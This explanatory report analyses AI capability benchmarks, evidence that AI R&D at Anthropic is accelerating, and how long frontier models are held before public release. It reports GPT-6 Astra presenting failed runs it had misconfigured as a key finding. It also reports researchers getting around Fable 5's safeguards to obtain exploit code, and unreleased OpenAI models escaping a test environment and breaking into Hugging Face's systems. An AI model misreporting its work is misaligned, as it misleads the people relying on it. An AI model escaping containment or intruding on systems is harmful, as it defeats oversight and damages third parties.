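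The models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this weakness to training, because reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the solution, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

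### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours a project, which is longer than the longest horizon METR could reliably measure before November. The Decoder puts the combined price at $144,000, an average of $600 a project.

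An agent has to complete each project from start to finish. Human graders compare its work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The scores for the middle four models below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last score comes from Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

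| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (with Claude Cowork) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

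The Center for AI Safety tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a stronger scaffold than earlier models had, which probably accounts for some of the improvement over Opus 4.6. But the choice of model clearly matters a great deal, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same round. A year ago, a client who sent an agent all 240 jobs would have got six acceptable results. Now the client would get about 99, and the other 141 would fall short of the professional's work.

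### An employer's standard

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new hire would get. Each model got one attempt at each task, without human help.

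Epoch's staff graded the output against a rubric of what they would require of an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because models may be meeting the easier requirements first.

Two of their examples show what the missing 35% can involve. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style but still designed a graph too crowded to communicate anything, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The first mistake is more worrying for an employer, because a hurried manager could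 easily have accepted the finding.

No model passed any task in the November round. Hong gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the ECI. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This limits how much a model can improve its work by rechecking it, because it may not recognise the better version.

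### Rapid gains and failed tasks

How fast progress looks in these tests depends heavily on the pass mark. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten on only about 1% of attempts. At 82% per requirement, it succeeds on 14% of attempts, and at 95%, on 60%. An employer who accepts only complete work would see almost no acceptable work for a long time and then a sudden rise, even if the model had been improving steadily. Real requirements aren't independent, and a model that always fails the hardest one will never pass. Still, this probably helps explain why the Remote Labor Index stayed below 5% for months and then rose sharply.

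A video game gives a cleaner example, because the task stays the same and only the difficulty setting changes. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, frontier models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a long strategy card game, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

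The time horizon's pass mark has the same problem, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. On the curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon reaches 95% reliability only on tasks of nine minutes or less. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so progress at a stricter standard may be just as fast, though it starts from a much lower level.

METR's older tasks are also tidier than most jobs, so reliability doesn't explain everything. The tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, and they need little background knowledge. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. A model can therefore double its horizon on checkable software tasks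 without getting much better at deciding which experiment to run or what a chart should leave out.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes similar unevenness, based on Mollick's use of the model before its launch. He finds that Fable 5.2 nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but is still well behind people in parts of many tasks. He writes that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

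Epoch's result also slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch removes tasks they have mastered from the test. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing mastered tasks, models could take over more of its work while still failing every task left in the test.

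## Judging whether progress is speeding up

Progress is speeding up only if the rate of improvement is rising, and whether it is rising depends on the scale. If the best time horizon goes from six hours to 12 in one period and to 24 in the next, the gain in hours doubles but the growth rate stays the same. Analysts usually take the logarithm of the horizon, so that steady doubling becomes a straight line and only a shrinking doubling time counts as acceleration. They use the ECI without this step because Epoch already treats it as linear.

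### Choosing the data and the curves

Anyone testing for acceleration has to choose a metric, which models to count and which curves to try, then compare how well the curves fit the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) varied each of these choices to see whether the answer changed.

The analysis used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It also selected data points in four ways. The first kept only models that beat every earlier model on release. The second kept the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records. The fourth also used daily values, but took them from a sloping line drawn from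 each record to the next.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each dataset.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The rate is constant |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and constant rate |
| Line with at most one break | The rate may change once, on a date estimated from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
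| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The rate rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A curve with more adjustable parts will nearly always fit past data better, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch therefore compared how well the curves predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, measured the curve's error in predicting later scores, then added one more model and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their average error over the next six months. Epoch also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the period, would change which curve did best.

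Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best fit was separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual metrics about as well, so the test supports acceleration much more strongly than it supports any particular curve. The choice of curve matters for forecasts because two lines and a hyperbola can closely match over the past two years but give completely different predictions for the next two.

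Fitting two separate lines also relies on hindsight. In June 2024 nobody outside the companies could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had been released. Extending the old non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives an ECI of about 144, almost 19 points below Claude Fable 5's score. No curve fitted to the earlier models would have shown that a new training method was coming.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the WeirdML index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone undetected. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so they can't show whether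 progress also sped up on work that is harder to check.

### Why frequent releases can look like faster progress

Suppose a company's best model improves steadily by 12 points a year, and the company releases its latest version once a year. The gap between the company's best model and the public one grows from zero to 12 points between releases, so it averages six points. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The best public score therefore gains an extra 5.5 points during the switch, although the company is improving no faster.

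A trend fitted to the best score on each day would show those 5.5 points as acceleration. Drawing a sloping line between releases removes most of the effect, which is why Epoch included that version. Its conclusions held in all four versions.

Frequent releases create a second problem when the scores are noisy. If a company releases five equally good models and each ECI score has an independent error of about three points either way, the highest of the five scores will be about two points too high on average. A period with many releases therefore tends to produce higher records than a period with few. This bias is small compared with two years of progress but large compared with three months of progress.

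Comparing pairs of models is even less reliable. The scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released eight weeks apart, imply a rate of 25 points a year, while those of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, released by the same company in the same summer, imply roughly 6. With an error of three points on each score, the Opus rate could be off by about 27 points a year in either direction. If the industry's pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, scores would be only 3.5 points higher after three months than without the doubling, and 14 points higher after a year, so it would take most of a year to see the change clearly.

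### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published on 5 November and covers models the public has never used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

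Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline and removes any distortion from the company's choice of release dates.

The scores were on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared the trend since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025.

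| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the year to October 2026. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

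The assumed spread matters so much because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve behind the ECI counts a rise from 95% to 97.5% as 0.72 units of capability, but a rise from 50% to 52.5% as only 0.10. Near the top of a test, a few extra correct answers can therefore look like a lot of progress, and a slightly different curve can make that apparent progress much smaller.

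METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the early scores were too low, the true figure is probably closer to 1.4. METR's overall judgment also draws on interviews and internal measures. Most of the team settled on about two.

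Readers can't check most of that extra evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of what METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but Anthropic also benefits from controlling what the public learns about its research. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

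Three other details affect how far to trust the result. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

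METR's estimate is about gains on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely these gains track ability in the wider world. News reports made the estimate sound broader than it was. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

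### A straight line outside and a bend inside

METR's result seems to conflict with Epoch's September data. On the public ECI, the best reasoning models stayed close to one straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, which is eight months after Anthropic's trend is supposed to have doubled.

Both can be right, because the public line follows whichever company is ahead. At least six of its 13 models came from OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If a company is five points behind the frontier and improves by 29 points a year while the frontier rises by 14, it needs about four months to catch up. Until then, its acceleration doesn't show up in a record of the best model.

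Nostalgebraist also finds Anthropic's later break in the ordinary ECI, using only public models. If that is right, the AECI can't have created the break, but it could still exaggerate it if Anthropic's internal benchmarks happen to favor what its newest models do best.

Release delays could also hide some of the acceleration from the public. A constant delay of two months would move Anthropic's line to the right without changing its slope. If the delay grew from one month to four over a year, the public line would flatten, because the public would receive only nine months of progress in 12 months. A company improving by 29 points a year would then appear to improve by about 22.

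It is also possible that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The jump would most likely have come with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in Anthropic's larger top tier, which scored well above the earlier trend. In that case, later models' scores should stay roughly the same distance above the old trend line, whereas a lasting change of pace should widen the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a case for a jump, but says the internal models rule it out because adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

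A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points on METR's graph quite well. dprkay (2026) found this by redrawing the graph with Claude in *dprkay's Shortform*. On this reading, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than METR's main figure suggests. The choice between the two readings depends on a few unreleased models whose scores all have some error, so 1.6 is about as defensible as 1.9.

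Public scores should soon help settle this question. METR's graph shows Anthropic's recent scores rising by about 29 AECI points a year. If the two indexes have similar units and the public frontier had risen at that rate from Fable 5's score in June, the best public model would have scored around 170 in September. The best score was 166, from GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly on Epoch's old line. By January 2027, the old line reaches about 170, and the faster one would reach 179. That difference is too large for error in one model's score to explain. A best score near 170 would mean that the acceleration hadn't reached the public, though it wouldn't prove METR wrong about Anthropic's internal models.

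### Reinforcement learning, compute and staff

Even if Anthropic did speed up, AI may not be the main cause. Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may have had the same break in trend a year after OpenAI, whose break came in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning began to pay off. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Each company's pace has doubled once, but the industry's frontier hasn't sped up twice.

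The timing gives this explanation some support. METR also believes that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. Claude could have been helping with a lot of work it didn't lead, but it is hard to see how that help alone could have doubled the pace four months earlier.

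The disagreement is mostly about what happened after the break. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. Anthropic's scores should follow a new, steeper straight line if reinforcement learning was a one-time improvement in method, or a line that keeps getting steeper if AI is doing more of the research each month. Nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break, but a gentle curve would be easy to miss in a year of noisy scores.

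The 80% figure is easy to misread. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's report to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That matches splitting the doubling into two factors that multiply, with AI contributing 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributing 2^0.2, or 1.15. Attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI would instead give 1.8. Either number carries all the uncertainty in both of METR's estimates.

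Compute is a less likely cause. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Steady growth in compute presumably helps explain why the line rises, but not why it bent. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. More revenue pays for more compute, so spending on compute could cause a future bend.

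Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Both could be right, since more staff and better tools would each increase the number of experiments. METR's benchmark comparison can't separate the two effects, because Anthropic didn't hold its headcount constant while it adopted AI.

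### How much of the research AI does

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic, up from under 1%. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they take people. The ratings come partly from Claude, so a change in how generously it rates could affect the trend, but could hardly explain the whole rise.

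OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers agent use, research activity and results. According to The Rundown AI, the agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

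These averages also depend on what researchers delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Suppose a team delegated only these two kinds of task. If checks rose from a fifth of the total to three-fifths, average success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, so some of its increase probably comes from researchers learning what to delegate.

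Use of agents is growing faster than success rates. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August, at customer prices. By October the figure was $2,400. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. When OpenAI asked staff who came up with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining.

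Controlled tasks show more clearly what AI can do when the goal is fixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

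Choosing the next step is closer to what limits research. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best November 2025 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, so the result doesn't mean Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, and it suggests judgment is getting better too, though more slowly than coding.

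### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

Employees report far larger speed-ups than the benchmarks show. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a March survey of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

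METR had already objected to this kind of evidence in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a no. METR had found in earlier research that it was difficult to get accurate answers to such questions. People who spend the day directing several agents may well feel much faster, but they rarely see how much they would have done without them.

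Counting output has similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code is easier to write, people also take on work they would previously have thought not worth the effort. Some of it is useful, such as long-postponed repairs, but on average it is probably less valuable than the work they used to prioritize.

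The more important objection is that research has bottlenecks. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That work 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.7 | 10 |

A company could therefore speed up about 55% of its work twelvefold and only double its overall pace. The remaining work includes waiting for large training runs, deciding which results to trust and choosing what to try next. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. A small example came in October, when OpenAI published AI-written mathematics and the next day withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others.

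Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress much more significant than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity, because researchers who work 1.7 times as fast still share the same chips for their experiments. To speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, AI has to make their labour considerably more than 1.7 times as productive, or help them get more out of each experiment.

The formula sets a firm limit only while p stays the same. If AI takes over more kinds of work, the slow part shrinks and the ceiling rises, from two in the table's first row to ten in its last. Anthropic argues that AI could keep speeding up progress even without good research judgment, because most progress comes from scaling something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training,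 although staff described early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, it said an overall speedup of more than two was plausible, though it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

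*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. For forecasts of 2027, this finding may matter more than whether the current multiple is 1.6 or 1.9. It is among the hardest of METR's findings to check, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

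## Measuring how long models are held before public release

METR's assessment of Anthropic included models that only the company's staff could use. How far the public lags behind such models depends partly on how long developers hold them before release. Measuring that delay requires knowing when a model became available internally and when it was released publicly, but developers often publish only the release date.

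### Choosing the start and the end

The delay before public release can be measured from the end of pretraining, the first internal deployment or the announcement. Counting from the end of pretraining gives the longest delay, but includes time when the developer is still building the model. The announcement is the easiest to date and gives the shortest delay, but starting there leaves out everything the company did in private. First internal deployment is the best starting point for most purposes, because from then on the company's staff can use a model that the public can't.

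Even that event can be vague. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety evaluations that a model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted use before staff could use Astra models more widely as coding agents. An analyst could count from the start of restricted use or of wider use. METR used the later kind of date in its timeline of Anthropic's models, the day most employees could use each model.

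A staged release also makes it unclear when the holding period ends. OpenAI's system card announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but Axios reported that day that selected organisations would get it first and paying customers "in the coming days". On 4 September it was reaching business customers and subscribers on $100 or $200 monthly plans, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. On 5 September, Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*, reported that OpenAI was opening it to $20 subscribers. On 13 September, Parvez (2026), in *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, was still writing for readers who were waiting, though a how-to article is weak evidence that many of them were. Public release therefore began on 4 September for anyone willing to pay $100 a month, but a study of ordinary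 subscribers should use 5 September or later.

The best evidence for a date is the developer's own dated announcement, followed by news reports from the same day. Reports published before a launch are less reliable because the launch can slip. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, written before the launch, gives 9 July as the launch date. Epoch AI's data also list 9 July as the release date, so the model apparently launched on time.

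If no source gives a model's exact release date, two documents can sometimes narrow it to a range. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 refers to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Artificial Analysis published test results for the model in September, so Fable 5.1 came out in August or September. That range is precise enough for a long-term trend but not for measuring a two-week delay.

### The delays under each choice

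| Model | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Reported discovery, November 2023 | Public preview, 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
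| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public return, 1 July 2026 | 127 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited release, 26 June 2026 | Public, 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Limited release, 3 September 2026 | Public, 4 September 2026 | 1 day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Limited release, 30 September 2026 | Public, 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Limited release, late October 2026 | Public, 10 November 2026 | About 2 weeks |
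| Claude Fable 5.2 | Internal use, day unknown | Public, 9 November 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Announcement, 17 November 2026 | Public, 17 November 2026 | None |

The delays fall from ten months to zero, but mostly because they are measured from different starting events. GPT-4's delay is counted from the end of pretraining, so it includes months of further training and testing. OpenAI disclosed only the month pretraining ended, which means the delay could be anywhere from 195 to 225 days.

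The start date for o1 is the least reliable in the table. It comes from press reports in November 2023 about Q*, a research breakthrough at OpenAI. OpenAI probably spent much of the next ten months turning a promising method into a finished model, so the figure is better evidence of how long an advance can stay out of public view than of how long OpenAI held back o1.

Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with an exact day for its first wide internal use.

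### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems. An early version passed, and staff got access to it on 24 February.

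In testing, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release, largely for this reason. On 7 April, it instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the public, on 9 June. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

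Public access lasted three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

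The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from its smallest tier. If so, the Amazon researchers had found a gap in the safeguards but no new danger. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting the order lifted. The company also says the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail.

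*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. Four days later, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 127 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview.

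Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic restored access through its own apps and developer platform first, so customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer.

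Anthropic's own decisions account for the first 105 of the 127 days. The public then had access for three days before the order removed it for the remaining 19. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, written before the controls were lifted, says Anthropic had voluntarily held back Mythos for "4 months and counting". That is slightly unfair, since by then the public had briefly had a Mythos-class model and the government had taken it away.

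### Why the public model was not the first internal one

Strictly speaking, the 105 days aren't the release lag of any single model. On 24 February, staff received an early snapshot, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Anthropic kept training the model and gave partners a later version in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of "a new large language model" and treats Mythos Preview as a separate, earlier model. Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests and slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended.

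Mythos Preview never had a public release, so its release lag has no end date. Fable 5 was released, but the exact start of its lag is unknown. Outside testers and government agencies attacked its safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the model must have existed for at least a few weeks by then. On 7 April, Anthropic was still calling Mythos Preview its most capable model, a description it gave to Mythos 5 in June, so the finished Mythos 5 probably didn't exist in early April. That would put Fable 5's lag between a few weeks and nine weeks. Staff may have used early snapshots before that, as they did with Mythos Preview.

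The 105 days are still useful because they measure how long Anthropic's staff had a model of this class before the public did. This is closer to a capability lag than a release lag, so it does not mean that Anthropic had a finished Fable 5 in February and waited until June to sell it.

### GPT-5.6 and the autumn releases

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on the day the government let American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that OpenAI had told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making such a process permanent. It widened the preview a few days before the public release on 9 July.

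Those 13 days cover only the last part of the delay. OpenAI had already spent "multiple weeks" attacking its own safeguards and repairing them. It also reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks, but how long that took depends on how many chips ran at once. With 10,000 chips, it would have taken about three days.

The one-day figure for GPT-6 Astra is even less informative. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls and "soon after" concluded that Astra might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Astra must have existed in some form well before September, so the true release lag was probably weeks or months. Some of that time went into further training, since OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new controls.

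Google took 13 days to go from unveiling Gemini 4 Argon to announcing public access. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported on 30 September that a small group of cybersecurity partners would get the model first. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, companies and consumers on 13 October. Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Carbon a few weeks later.

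GPT-6.2 Astra had no visible delay. Rojas reports that OpenAI released it simultaneously to developers and in its ChatGPT Work and Codex products on 17 November. Subscribers on the $20 plan got it the same day, whereas in September they had waited at least two days for the first Astra.

### What a delay costs in capability

Multiplying a delay by the pace of progress gives a rough idea of how far the frontier moves while a model is held back:

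capability cost = ECI points per year × days of delay / 365

At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, models improve by 14 × 105/365, or 4.0 points, in 105 days. That is almost as much as the 4.8-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would correspond to eight points.

| Delay | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 0.5 | 1.0 |
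| 42 days | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 105 days | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 127 days | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 16.3 |

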